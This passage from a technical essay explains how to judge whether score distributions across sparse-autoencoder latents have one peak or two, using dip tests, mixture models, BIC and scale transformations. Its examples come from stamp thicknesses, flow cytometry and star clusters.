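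A shallow valley between peaks is hard for any test to detect. In *critband*, a Python package for finding critical bandwidths, Zhang and Wang (2026) drew a sample of 600 from each of two equal mixtures whose component means were only 2.5 standard deviations apart. An existing test in R gave p-values of 0.25 and 0.055. Both densities have two peaks, so the test missed the second peak each time at the 0.05 level, though Zhang and Wang consider these results correct.

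### How many peaks are there in a set of stamps?

The best-known test case for counting peaks is a set of thickness measurements from 485 Mexican stamps of the 1872 Hidalgo issue. The printers ran short of ordinary paper and used several other kinds. Collectors want to know how many kinds were used because thick stamps are rarer and the price depends on rarity. Stamp catalogues do not classify the issue by thickness, so statisticians have tried to work out the number of paper types by counting the peaks in the measurements.

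The number of peaks depends heavily on the smoothing. In 1983 a philatelist drew a histogram of the thickness of 437 of the stamps, using wide bins, and concluded that there were two kinds of paper. With the full set, one standard rule for choosing the bandwidth gives 0.0039 mm and two peaks, as Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues show, while another gives 0.0012 mm and nine peaks. Both rules aim to estimate the whole curve accurately, not to count peaks. Automatic rules can do much worse. Zhang and Wang got 772 peaks from one of them on a sample of 500 from a mixture of two well-separated normals.

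Tests do not remove the difficulty unless their error rates are right. Alan Izenman and Charles Sommer applied Silverman's test to the stamps in 1988 and settled on seven peaks, after deciding to stop at the first p-value above 0.4. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test with more simulated samples and added their own:

| Number of peaks tested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
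| Silverman's p-value | 0.018 | 0.394 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.488 |
| Combined test's p-value | 0 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.506 | 0.574 | 0.566 | 0.376 |

Silverman's test gives contradictory results. It accepts that there are at most two peaks but rejects that there are at most six, even though any density with at most two peaks also has at most six. The combined test rejects one, two and three peaks and accepts four, at about 0.079, 0.091, 0.101 and 0.108 mm.

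The extra peaks probably come from a few unusually thick stamps. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their simulated distributions, which had two tight clumps and 4% of its values scattered elsewhere. At the 1% level, Silverman's test wrongly rejected the hypothesis of two peaks in 36% of samples of 1,000. A few latents with unusual scores could cause the same error when the test is applied to a dictionary.

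Four is the best-supported number of peaks, but there may not be four types of paper. In their reading, the first peak is lopsided because the manufacturers altered the paper, and the last two correspond to a medium and a thick paper used in 1872. That interpretation relies on the history of the stamp issue as well as on the curve. Watermarks on 29 of the stamps provide more direct evidence because they identify two of the papers without any measurement of thickness.

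### Significance in a large dictionary

Small samples are rarely the problem with SAEs. If a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, the tests can detect peaks too small to matter. Scaling from the 63-value example, a dip of about 0.0015 in a dictionary of 100,000 latents would have roughly the same p-value of 0.09, and a tight group of 300 latents far from the rest is enough to produce it. The dip test is conservative, but this gives little protection because its threshold shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, while the dip of a density with two peaks does not. Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman (2014), in *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering*, prove that if the density has a dip of $\delta$, the chance that a large sample misses it is below $2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With 100,000 independent scores and a $\delta$ of 0.01, that bound is 1.3%.

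A researcher therefore needs a measure of how big the departure from one peak is, not just a p-value. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, propose to standardize the dip:

$$Z = \frac{D - \mu_n}{\sigma_n}$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in uniform samples of size $n$. They estimated both from 20,000 simulated samples at each of 183 sample sizes. A $Z$ above 1.85 corresponds closely to a p-value below 0.05 at any sample size. On 88,528 distributions of the political leanings of YouTube users, this threshold agreed with the ordinary dip test 99.9% of the time.

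$Z$ is comparable between samples of different sizes only when the density has one peak. Otherwise it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, as Di Martino and colleagues' own analysis shows, even though they present it as comparable. For one strongly two-peaked density, the average $Z$ was 7.5 in samples of 20 to 50 and 87 in samples of more than 1,000. Because $Z$ measures the strength of the evidence for a second peak rather than the peak's size, a dictionary of 64,000 latents would get about twice the $Z$ of a dictionary of 16,000 with the same two-peaked distribution of scores.

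For very large samples, they suggest correcting $Z$ by computing it on a random subset of, say, 100 scores, repeating this 30 times and averaging the values. The result hardly changed as they increased the full sample from 150 to 72,000. They also drew two samples from a density with a faint second peak. The peak was significant in the ordinary test with 100,000 values but not with 1,000, and the corrected $Z$ was below 1.85 for both. They call this the correct answer, which is debatable because the second peak was real. The subset size in effect limits how small a peak the test can detect. In a subset of 100, a group with 1% of the latents has one member on average, and no test could find a peak there.

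For a large dictionary, it is simpler to report the dip itself. Di Martino and colleagues give the dip's dependence on sample size as a reason to standardize it, but that dependence comes from random noise, which is small with this many scores. By a standard inequality, the staircase $F_n$ stays within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/2n}$ of the true cumulative distribution with probability 95%, and the error in the dip is then no larger than that. For 100,000 independent scores the margin is 0.004. For 1,000 it is 0.043, which is too wide to be useful.

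For two equal normal groups, the dip statistic is about 0.005 when the means are 2.5 standard deviations apart, 0.017 at 3 and 0.046 at 4. With 100,000 latents, all three values would be highly significant, but the valley between the peaks would be barely visible at 2.5.

Researchers also tend to look at several scores, layers and dictionaries, which makes it more likely that at least one will appear to have two peaks by chance. The usual remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. Azizyan and colleagues apply the dip test to every column of a data set and also divide by the number of observations.

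### Latents are not independent draws

R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality* defines the test for values drawn independently from the same distribution. The latents in one dictionary do not meet this condition because they are trained together to reconstruct the same activations, so what one latent captures affects what is left for the others. In a TopK SAE, one latent can also displace another because only $k$ can be active on each input.

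The resulting p-values can be too low or too high. Suppose that a dictionary of 100,000 latents consists of 25,000 groups of four, with nearly identical scores within each group, as might happen if many features split. The scores then carry only as much information as 25,000 independent ones, so chance dips are about twice as large as they would be with 100,000 independent scores, and false alarms become more common. If competition instead spreads the scores more evenly than chance would, the dips will be smaller than independent scores would produce, and the test could miss real peaks.

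A researcher who only wants to describe one finished dictionary does not need a p-value, because the histogram already includes every latent and there is no sampling error. A p-value matters for claims about what the training procedure tends to produce, and for those claims one dictionary is one observation, however many latents it has. A researcher can therefore train several SAEs from different seeds, compute the dip and the position of the valley in each, and use the variation between runs as the margin of error. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 would give 96 dips for a score such as firing frequency. Even 96 runs on the same activations show only how much the seed matters, and generalizing to other models or other text requires training on those too.

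### Ties and spikes

All three measures assume that scores vary continuously, so that no two are exactly equal, but many per-latent scores take only a limited set of values. A reappearance rate based on 95 other SAEs can take only 96 values, and an automatic interpretability score based on 14 test passages can take only 15. Firing frequencies come from whole-number counts, so on a logarithmic scale the rarest latents pile up at separate points. Latents that fired once are 0.3 away in $\log_{10}$ from those that fired twice, with none in between.

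Ties alone can create a large dip. Suppose a score takes 15 values, with an equal share of latents at each. The staircase then has 15 jumps of 1/15, and a single-peaked $G$ can match only one of them, so the dip is at least 1/30, or 0.033. That is as large as the dip from two well-separated groups, even though the bar chart of the scores is flat.

The usual remedy for tied values is to add a little random noise. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues added a random amount of up to 0.0005 mm in either direction to each stamp measurement. Greene and colleagues replace each set of tied values with random values spread evenly between the neighbouring scores. This is reasonable when the ties come from rounding, because the true values were spread out before rounding.

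Adding noise is wrong for a spike, where many latents share one value for a reason. Dead latents all have a firing frequency of exactly zero, and spreading them over a range would invent differences between them. If they are left in and make up 10% of the latents, the dip is at least 0.05 unless $G$ has its peak at zero, and such a $G$ fits well only if the other latents become steadily rarer at higher frequencies. A spike at the edge of the range also violates the assumptions of the smoothing methods. For example, the combined test requires a bounded density with a continuous slope, which rules out spikes and also densities that rise without limit at the ends, like that of $\sin^2\theta$ in the previous section. It is better to report the share of dead latents separately and test only the latents that fire.

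## Fitting mixtures and counting components

When two groups of latents overlap so much that their scores form a single peak, no test for a second peak can find them. Fitting a mixture sometimes can, because it uses the whole shape of the distribution, but the researcher has to assume a shape for each component, usually a normal curve. According to *Bias in Estimation of a Mixture of Normal Distributions*, Pearson used this approach in 1894 on the ratio of forehead to body length in 1,000 crabs from the Bay of Naples.

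### Expectation-maximization

A mixture of two normals has five unknowns: the weight $p$ of the first component, two means and two standard deviations. The usual estimates are the values with the highest likelihood, which is the probability density that the model gives to all the observed scores together. No formula gives these values directly. But if we knew which component each latent came from, we could compute the mean and standard deviation of each group. And if we knew the five parameters, we could compute the probability that a latent with score $x_i$ came from the first component:

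$$r_i = \frac{p\,f_1(x_i)}{p\,f_1(x_i) + (1-p)\,f_2(x_i)}$$

This is the latent's membership probability. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two calculations:

1. Choose starting values for the five parameters.
2. In the expectation step, compute $r_i$ for every latent.
3. In the maximization step, re-estimate the parameters, counting each latent as a fraction $r_i$ of a member of the first component and $1-r_i$ of a member of the second. The new $p$ is the average of the $r_i$, and the new first mean is $\sum r_i x_i / \sum r_i$.
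4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters stop changing. No round ever lowers the likelihood.

A fit to the same six scores, 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, can start with equal weights, means of 4 and 6, and standard deviations of 3. The first expectation step gives the score 0 a probability of 0.75 of belonging to the lower component, and the score 10 a probability of 0.25. The maximization step then moves the means to 3.3 and 6.7. By the eighth round, the means have reached 1 and 9, and the membership probabilities are all close to 0 or 1.

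The mixture that EM fits can depend on its starting values. If both components start with the same mean and spread, every latent gets the same membership probability, so the next step gives the components identical means and spreads again and EM never separates them. *A modular computational framework for automated peak extraction from ion mobility spectra* notes that EM finds only a local optimum, which makes reasonable starting values crucial. Researchers usually run EM from many random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

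A mixture can have a very high likelihood without describing the scores well. If one component centres on a single score and its standard deviation shrinks toward zero, its density there grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. Tied scores make the problem worse because a very narrow component can then capture many latents at once. A common remedy is to maximize a penalized likelihood, which includes a penalty for very small standard deviations.

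### A membership probability in numbers

Suppose that a fit to the base-10 logarithms of firing frequencies gives a rare group with 30% of the latents, a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a common group with 70%, a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. A latent that fires on one token in 50,000 has a score of −4.7. The density at that score is 0.666 for the rare group and 0.094 for the common one, so the probability that the latent belongs to the rare group is

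$$r = \frac{0.3 \times 0.666}{0.3 \times 0.666 + 0.7 \times 0.094} = 0.75$$

If the mixture model is right, assigning each latent to its more probable component gives the fewest errors on average (*Mixture models for gene expression experiments with two species*).

The same fit assigns the rarest latents to the common group. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million has a score of −8, which is six standard deviations below the rare group's mean but only five below the common group's. Its probability of belonging to the rare group is less than 1%, although it fires far more rarely than a typical member of that group. This happens whenever the spreads differ, because the wider component has the higher density far enough out in both directions. A researcher who sorts latents by membership probability should therefore check which group the extreme ones are assigned to.

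Calculating a membership probability also requires assuming that there are two components. If most features in a dictionary have probabilities near 0 or 1, the fitted components overlap little, but a two-component fit produces two components whether or not the features form two groups.

### Why the usual test fails

A mixture of two normals always fits at least as well as one normal, since one normal is a special case of it. The natural measure of improvement is the likelihood ratio statistic,

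$$LR = 2(\ell_2 - \ell_1)$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the logarithms of the highest likelihoods with one component and with two. In ordinary problems, if the simpler model is true, $LR$ follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. Here there are three extra parameters, but the rule does not hold. *Detecting SNPs with interactive effects on a quantitative trait* (2018), a genetics paper, gives the two reasons: the second component's weight is zero, at the edge of its allowed range, and its other parameters are then meaningless.

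The effect of the edge is easiest to see when both components are known and only the second one's weight is uncertain. If the true weight is zero, the best-fitting value falls below zero by chance about half the time. Since a weight cannot be negative, the estimate is then exactly zero, and so is $LR$. *Parametric estimation and tests through divergences and duality technique* (2008) reports that the limiting distribution of $LR$ is half a spike at zero and half a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This lowers the threshold for a 5% test from 3.84 to 2.71.

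The meaningless parameters have the opposite effect and tend to raise $LR$. When the second component's weight is zero, its mean and spread don't affect the density, so the fit can place it wherever chance has produced a small clump. This amounts to testing every possible location and reporting the best result. The typical size of $LR$ depends on the range of means and spreads the researcher allows, so no single table of thresholds can cover every case.

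### Bootstrap and BIC

In 1987, McLachlan proposed solving this by simulating the distribution of $LR$. The researcher fits one normal to the scores, draws many artificial samples from it, and fits both models to each sample. The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose $LR$ exceeds the real one. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) calls this extremely computer-intensive, because every artificial sample needs its own EM runs. To count components, researchers compare one component with two, then two with three, and stop when the improvement is no longer significant.

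For a long time the bootstrap lacked a proof, and *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) warned that nothing guaranteed a good approximation. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) then proved that the simulated thresholds are correct in large samples when testing for a single component, and *Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (2019) extended the result to normal components in several dimensions. *Estimating the Number of Components in Panel Data Finite Mixture Regression Models* (2025) applies the bootstrap to economic data.

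The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is much cheaper, since it requires only one fit of each model:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = k \ln n - 2\ell$$

Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of latents, and a lower value is better. A mixture of two normals has five parameters and a single normal has two, so BIC favors two components when $LR$ is above $3\ln n$, which is about 21 for 1,000 latents and 35 for 100,000. Akaike's criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 per parameter regardless of sample size, so it favors two components when $LR$ is above 6.

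Both the bootstrap and BIC treat the scores as independent, but scores of latents from the same dictionary are not. If splitting made every score appear four times, $LR$ would quadruple, while BIC's threshold would rise by only $3\ln 4$, or about 4.

### One skewed population, two components

A more serious problem is that both methods compare one normal component with two, so they can favor two simply because the scores are not normal. *Model misspecification* (Tarpey, Yun and Petkova, 2008) points out that mixtures of normals are often indistinguishable from a single non-normal population. If a population has a long right tail, for instance, one normal component can fit the bulk of the scores and a second, wider one can fit the tail.

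In a large dictionary, even slight skewness can lead BIC to select two components. A gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.1 looks normal in a histogram, but fitting a single normal loses about 0.0008 of log-likelihood per latent against the true density. Two normals recover nearly all of that loss, so $LR$ is about $0.0017n$, which exceeds $3\ln n$ above around 18,000 latents. In dictionaries larger than this, BIC will usually select two components for a population that has one.

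The best-documented cases come from psychology. Growth mixture models sort people into classes by how their scores change over time. In 2003 Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed that these models can favour several classes when the data come from a single group but are not normally distributed. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues extended this work in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-*t* family of continuous growth mixture models* (2020), using Bauer and Curran's growth model. They simulated people from a single group, each measured five times. The average score rose by 0.8 per occasion, and people varied somewhat in starting level and slope. The measurements were normal, slightly skewed (skewness 1) or strongly skewed (skewness 1.6). They generated 500 samples for each combination of distribution and four sample sizes, 6,000 data sets in all, and fitted a one-class and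 a two-class model to each.

When the data were normal, the bootstrap test wrongly found two classes in 3% of samples at every size. BIC's error rate fell from 35% with 50 people to zero with 3,200, while AIC was wrong at least 72% of the time. The table shows how often each method chose two classes when the data were strongly skewed. The last three columns use non-normal components. The t distribution has heavier tails than the normal, the skew normal can be asymmetric, and the skew t can have both properties.

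| People per sample | Bootstrap, normal | BIC, normal | BIC, t | BIC, skew normal | BIC, skew t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 4% | 15% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 800 | 41% | 41% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 47% | 0% |

With normal components, more data made the answer worse, because a larger sample gives stronger evidence against a single normal and the only alternative is a second class. A dictionary of 100,000 latents is far larger than the sample in the table's last row.

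Shader and Beauchaine (2021), in *A Monte Carlo evaluation of growth mixture modeling*, tested many more conditions (1,955, with 1,000 simulated samples each). They also found that a single skewed group was often fitted as several. But when the data contained two to four groups, the fits often had too few, unless the groups or the samples were large and the groups differed clearly. A mixture fit can therefore give too many groups or too few.

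### The replies to Bauer and Curran

Bauer and Curran's paper drew three published commentaries. Bengt Muthén argued that researchers should check classes against other information, such as people's backgrounds and what happened to them later. Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly objected to the idea of a true number of classes, arguing that every model is an approximation and that a model can be useful without being literally correct.

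Cudeck and Henly's objection is fair when the aim is only to describe a distribution. Guerra-Peña and colleagues distinguish using a mixture model to find real subgroups from using it to approximate an oddly shaped density, and consider it appropriate to interpret the classes only in the first case. *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (Chasani and Likas, 2020) illustrates the second use by modeling a single-peaked sample as a mixture of flat distributions laid side by side, which nobody would interpret as separate groups. But a researcher who discards the latents in one component is treating that component as a real subgroup, so its existence matters. Muthén's advice is then more useful, because the score's distribution alone can't show whether the subgroup exists.

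### Changing the shape of the components

Guerra-Peña and colleagues recommend skew t components for real data, and the table shows promising results for them, but the simulations only partly support the recommendation. Every data set contained one group, so they measured how often fits with skew t components found a false second group, but not how often such fits would miss a real one. A component flexible enough to fit a long tail can also absorb a small, real group in that tail.

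BIC is also unreliable for choosing the shape of the classes. In the largest, most skewed samples, the model with two t classes had the lowest average BIC, 18 points below that of the model with a single skew t class. A researcher who used BIC to choose both the shape and the number of classes would still have reported two groups.

Guerra-Peña and colleagues also fitted the models to the reading scores of 3,856 young children. BIC was lowest at five classes with normal components, six with either t or skew normal components, and four with skew t components. The researchers take the low count for the skew t as support for their simulations, but the true number of classes is unknown, and the model with six skew normal classes had the lowest BIC overall.

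Transforming the score is a simpler way to deal with skewness, and it can also change the groups. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* describes growth mixture models fitted to body mass index, which is skewed, and then to its logarithm. The largest class had nearly the same trajectory in both, but its share of people fell from 88% to 75%, and the other classes differed. If a second component of latents disappears when the researcher takes the logarithm of the scores, skewness is a more likely explanation for it than a distinct population.

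### A component known in advance

Sometimes a researcher can work out what the scores would look like if a latent had captured nothing. For MCS, this could be the distribution of scores for random directions. The components of a mixture need not have the same shape, so one of them can be fixed at this null density $f_0$:

$$f(x) = p_0 f_0(x) + (1-p_0) f_1(x)$$

The test for whether all the latents follow $f_0$ now compares the observed scores with $f_0$ itself, which is known, and doesn't involve normal curves. Skewness in $f_0$ does not distort the test because it is already part of the distribution being compared.

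The fixed component also gives an upper limit on the share of latents that belong to it, with no assumption about the shape of $f_1$. Suppose that half of all null scores would fall below 0.2, but only 10% of the latents in the dictionary do. If a share $p_0$ of the latents follow the null, then $0.5p_0$ can be at most 0.1, so $p_0$ is at most 20%. At least 80% of the latents therefore do not follow the null, though they may be of several kinds. This bound depends on the null being correct. If latents that capture nothing still tend to score higher than random directions, for example because they share the general shape of the activations, the researcher will count them as real.

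### Mixture fits and the dip test

Two equal normal groups with means exactly two standard deviations apart have one peak, but a mixture fit can still detect them. The $LR$ against the best single normal is about $0.0195n$, so BIC will typically choose two components once there are about 1,100 latents. A single flat-topped population with the same density would give the same result.

The dip test avoids this mistake because it allows a single population to have any one-peaked shape. In their study of animal ornaments, Clifton and colleagues therefore treated a test rejecting a single peak as stronger evidence than a better fit with several normal distributions.

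When the mixture fit gives two components but the dip test indicates one peak, the safest conclusion is that the scores don't follow a single normal distribution. Refitting with skewed components, or after transforming the scores, shows whether the second component remains when the shape changes. If it does, the researcher can check whether the latents in the two components differ in some other way, using the membership probabilities to identify those assigned most clearly to each.

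## How the formula of a score can create peaks

Taking the logarithm of a score can change both the number of components a mixture fit finds and the number of peaks in the histogram. For example, a researcher can describe how often a latent fires by its frequency or by the logarithm of that frequency. Both contain the same information and rank the latents in the same order, but one histogram can have a single peak while the other has two.

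### Peaks depend on the scale

Let $x$ be a score with density $f$, and let $y = g(x)$ be the same score on a new scale, where $g$ is smooth and always increasing. The latents between $x$ and $x + dx$ on the old scale lie between $y$ and $y + g'(x)\,dx$ on the new one. The same share of latents now occupies an interval $g'(x)$ times as wide, so the new density is

$$f_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{f(x)}{g'(x)}$$

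Where $g$ is steep, the rescaling spreads the latents out and lowers the density. Where $g$ is nearly flat, it crowds them together and raises the density. Peaks and valleys on the new scale occur where the slope of $f/g'$ is zero, which means

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = \frac{g''(x)}{g'(x)}$$

On the old scale they occur where $f'(x) = 0$. The two conditions agree for every density only if $g$ is a straight line.

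Rescaling scores with an increasing function $g$ can add or remove any number of peaks. If $g$ is the cumulative distribution of the scores, it replaces each score with the share of latents that score lower, which makes the density flat. A second increasing function can then turn the flat density into one with two or more peaks.

Transforming the scores of a true mixture does not change its weights. Dividing $p f_1 + (1-p) f_2$ by $g'$ gives $p\,(f_1/g') + (1-p)(f_2/g')$, where each term in brackets is the density of one group on the new scale. Each latent's probability of belonging to the first group is unchanged too, because $g'$ cancels. But the shapes of the components change, so fitting two normals before and after a transformation can give different estimates of $p$.

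### Shares between 0 and 1

Many scores are shares, such as the reappearance rate. A natural alternative scale for a share $q$ is its log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which runs from minus infinity to infinity. Suppose that the log-odds of the latents follow a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Since $dq/dz = q(1-q)$, the density of $q$ is the normal density of $z$ divided by $q(1-q)$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $z$ gives

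$$\frac{d}{dz}\ln f(q) = -\frac{z}{\sigma^2} + (2q - 1) = \tanh\frac{z}{2} - \frac{z}{\sigma^2}$$

Peaks and valleys occur where the curve $\tanh(z/2)$ meets the straight line $z/\sigma^2$. They always meet at $z = 0$, where $q = ½$. The curve has a slope of ½ there and flattens on both sides, so it meets the line again only if the line's slope, $1/\sigma^2$, is less than ½. The distribution of the share therefore has two peaks exactly when $\sigma^2 > 2$.

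Just above that threshold, the valley between the peaks is shallow. With a variance of 2.25, the peaks are at 0.22 and 0.78 and are only 2% higher than the valley. With a variance of 4, they are at 0.02 and 0.98 and are nearly twice as high as the valley. If the mean of the log-odds is not zero, the variance must be larger to produce two peaks. At a variance of 4, for instance, they appear only if the median share is between about 0.26 and 0.74.

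The reappearance rates that Gerasimov and colleagues computed could look two-peaked because converting log-odds to rates crowds extreme values near 0 and 1. If the log-odds of finding a latent again were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, about 23% of latents would have a rate above 0.95, the cut-off for "stable", and another 23% would have a rate below 0.05, the cut-off for "unstable". The two groups would be opposite ends of a single bell curve. This example does not show that the rates arose in this way, but two peaks in the rates cannot rule it out.

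The same mathematics applies to any score of the form $a/(a+b)$ with $a$ and $b$ positive, because its log-odds are $\ln a - \ln b$. One example is the ratio of decoder lengths that researchers use to compare two models in a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both at once. If $\ln a$ and $\ln b$ are independent and normal with the same mean, the score's distribution has two peaks when their variances sum to more than 2.

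Cosines bunch together near 1 but not near 0. Angles between 0 and 10 degrees have cosines from 0.985 to 1, while angles between 45 and 55 degrees have cosines from 0.57 to 0.71. A histogram of MCS therefore makes near-perfect matches look more alike than a histogram of the corresponding angles would.

### Logarithmic axes and latents that never fire

The slope of $g(x) = \ln x$ is $1/x$, so a score $x$ with density $f(x)$ has density $x f(x)$ on a logarithmic axis. The factor $x$ lowers the density where $x$ is near zero and raises it where $x$ is large.

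Plotting a score on a logarithmic axis can reveal real groups. Suppose that half the latents have exponentially distributed firing frequencies with an average of one in a million, and the other half have an average of one in 10,000. On a linear axis, the combined density has a single peak at a frequency of zero and falls steadily from there. On a logarithmic axis, it has a peak at each average, and the valley between them is about a fifth as high as the peaks. A logarithmic axis can also produce a misleading second peak. *In search of noise-induced bimodality* (2012) shows a distribution that has one peak on a linear axis, or at most a very faint second one, but two clear peaks after a log transformation.

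Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every frequency before taking the logarithm can keep dead latents on a logarithmic plot, all in one bin at $\log_{10}\varepsilon$. The distance between that bin and the other latents depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose the evaluation text has 10 million tokens and the rarest live latents have a frequency of $10^{-7}$. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-10}$, the dead latents form a separate spike three units to the left of the rarest live ones. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-7}$, the spike is only 0.3 units away and looks like the edge of the main group.

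The height of the spike depends on the amount of text. If firings are independent, a latent with a true frequency of $\omega$ has probability $e^{-\omega T}$ of never firing in $T$ tokens. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the true frequencies form a single normal distribution with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1. On 10 million tokens, about 13% of the latents would never fire, and the histogram would show a hump near −6 and a spike wherever the researcher plotted the latents that never fired. On a billion tokens, only about 0.2% would never fire, and the spike would almost disappear. A spike that shrinks as the researcher adds text contains rare latents that have not fired yet. Latents that can never fire would stay in the spike with any amount of text.

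### False peaks in flow cytometry

Immunologists had a similar problem with zeros. A flow cytometer measures light from dyes attached to individual cells. The signals range over four or five powers of ten, so researchers plotted them on logarithmic axes. Light from different dyes overlaps, and software subtracts the overlap. For cells that carry none of a given dye, this leaves values scattered around zero, about half of them negative.

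A logarithmic axis cannot show zero or negative values. If a population of cells is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the software puts the half at or below zero on the baseline. The density of the other half on the logarithmic axis is proportional to $x\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$, which peaks at $x = \sigma$. A single population therefore appears as two peaks separated by a valley, one on the baseline and the other one standard deviation above the population's true centre.

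*A New "Logicle" Display Method Avoids Deceptive Effects of Logarithmic Scaling* (Parks, Roederer and Moore, 2006) shows this split in two samples of mouse spleen cells, each with about 45% of its cells on the baselines. It reports that such plots led researchers to draw the boundaries of cell populations wrongly and to doubt overlap corrections that were correct. *Interpreting flow cytometry data* (Herzenberg, Tung and colleagues) reports three peaks on the logarithmic axis for a similar sample that has only two populations.

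The strongest evidence comes from plastic beads, because Parks and colleagues knew how many groups they had. They mixed unlabelled beads with beads that carried one dye. On logarithmic axes, between 45% and 80% of the corrected measurements fell on the baselines, where the contour lines looked like additional populations.

Their solution was a scale that is nearly linear around zero and nearly logarithmic for large values. A position $u$ on the logicle axis stands for the data value

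$$S(u) = T e^{-(m-w)}\left(e^{u-w} - p^2 e^{-(u-w)/p} + p^2 - 1\right), \qquad u \ge w$$

Here $T$ is the largest value on the axis and $m$ is the axis length in natural-log units. Zero is at $u = w$, and the negative side mirrors the positive side. The constant $p$ satisfies $w = 2p\ln p/(p+1)$. The second derivative of $S$ is zero at $u = w$, so the axis is almost linear there. At large $u$ the first exponential dominates and the axis is almost logarithmic.

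Parks and colleagues set the width of the linear part from the data. They take the fifth percentile of the negative values, $r$, and set $w = \frac12\big(m - \ln(T/|r|)\big)$. A cell cannot carry a negative amount of dye, so the negative values measure the size of the noise. With this scale, fewer than 1% of the bead measurements fell on the baselines.

They also tried adding a constant before taking the logarithm, as is done with $\varepsilon$ for dead latents, but this only reduced the false peak and did not remove it. This is consistent with the calculation for a population centred on zero, where adding two standard deviations before taking the logarithm still leaves the peak 0.41 standard deviations above the true centre.

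### Scores from a few test passages

An automatic interpretability score based on 14 test passages is a noisy estimate of the judge's true accuracy for a latent, and this noise can hide a second peak. If the judge's accuracy is 0.70 for half the latents and 0.85 for the rest, the expected distribution of scores has one peak, at 12 correct, with 14 passages per latent, but two peaks with 100.

If the latents' true accuracies have a single peak, sampling noise alone cannot create a second one as long as every latent is tested on the same number of passages and the judge's answers are independent. The expected change in the share of latents from $k$ to $k+1$ correct answers is proportional to a weighted average of the slope of the accuracy density, and the weights shift toward higher accuracies as $k$ grows. If the slope changes sign only once, from positive to negative, the expected shares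 also rise and then fall. A second peak can appear when the number of passages varies. If the judge's accuracy is 0.8 for every latent, the scores of latents tested on 40 passages cluster around 0.8, but about 41% of latents tested on only four passages get a perfect score, which can look like a separate group of excellent latents.

Histogram bins can also create peaks. Suppose that equal numbers of latents get 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 of the 14 passages right, which gives scores of 0.71, 0.79, 0.86, 0.93 and 1. With bins of width 0.1, the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 contains two of these scores, the next bin one, and the last bin two. The middle bar is half as tall as its neighbours even though each score is equally common. Plotting one bar for each possible score avoids this.

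### One population of star clusters or two?

A long dispute over a curved scale concerns globular clusters, dense balls of old stars that orbit galaxies. In many large galaxies, the distribution of cluster colours has two peaks, one blue and one red. Clusters with a larger share of elements heavier than helium (a higher metallicity) are redder, so astronomers took the peaks as evidence of two populations with different origins.

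Yoon, Yi and Lee (2006) argued in *Explaining the Color Distributions of Globular Cluster Systems in Elliptical Galaxies* that a single population of clusters can produce two colour peaks. In their model, colour is a wavy function of metallicity. It becomes several times more sensitive to metallicity between −0.9 and −0.6 on the usual logarithmic scale, because a type of old, helium-burning star changes colour abruptly there. This steep stretch corresponds to a large $g'$ and spreads the clusters over a wide range of colours, which leaves a valley between the peaks.

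A simulation of 100,000 star clusters of the same age, with normally distributed metallicities (mean −0.65, standard deviation 0.5), produced colours with two peaks, similar to those of real clusters in the galaxies NGC 4649 and M87. A straight-line relation between metallicity and colour did not reproduce the peaks. The relation does not have to curve sharply to produce them. A normal density is 61% as high one standard deviation from the mean as it is at the mean, so the density of colours is equal at those two points if the relation is 1.65 times as steep at the mean.

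The simulation showed only that one population could produce the peaks. Yoon and colleagues called for spectroscopy, which measures metallicity more directly than colour does. *The SLUGGS Survey* (Brodie, Usher and colleagues, 2012) measured calcium lines in the spectra of 71 clusters in NGC 3115, a galaxy whose clusters have an unusually clear colour split. Its models indicated that the helium-burning stars hardly affect these lines. A mixture of two normal distributions fitted the line strengths better than one, at the 99.8% level. Yoon's method, applied to the same clusters' colours, gives metallicities with only one peak.

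A better fit with two normals could in principle come from one skewed population, but further evidence makes that unlikely for NGC 3115. *On the Metallicity-Color Relations and Bimodal Color Distributions* (Cantiello and Blakeslee, 2007) had studied how the curvature affects different colours. If the curvature causes the split, metallicities inferred from different colours should differ in where the peaks are or how many clusters belong to each. *Globular clusters of NGC 3115 in the near-infrared* (Cantiello, Blakeslee and colleagues, 2014) applied this test. On average, the red group contained 55% of the clusters in five optical colours and 56% in 24 colours that combined optical and infrared light. The peaks were less clearly separated in the combined colours, and the results from purely infrared colours were inconclusive. The 2014 paper also found some curvature between colours, so the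 effect that Yoon and colleagues described seems to be real even in a galaxy with two metallicity groups.

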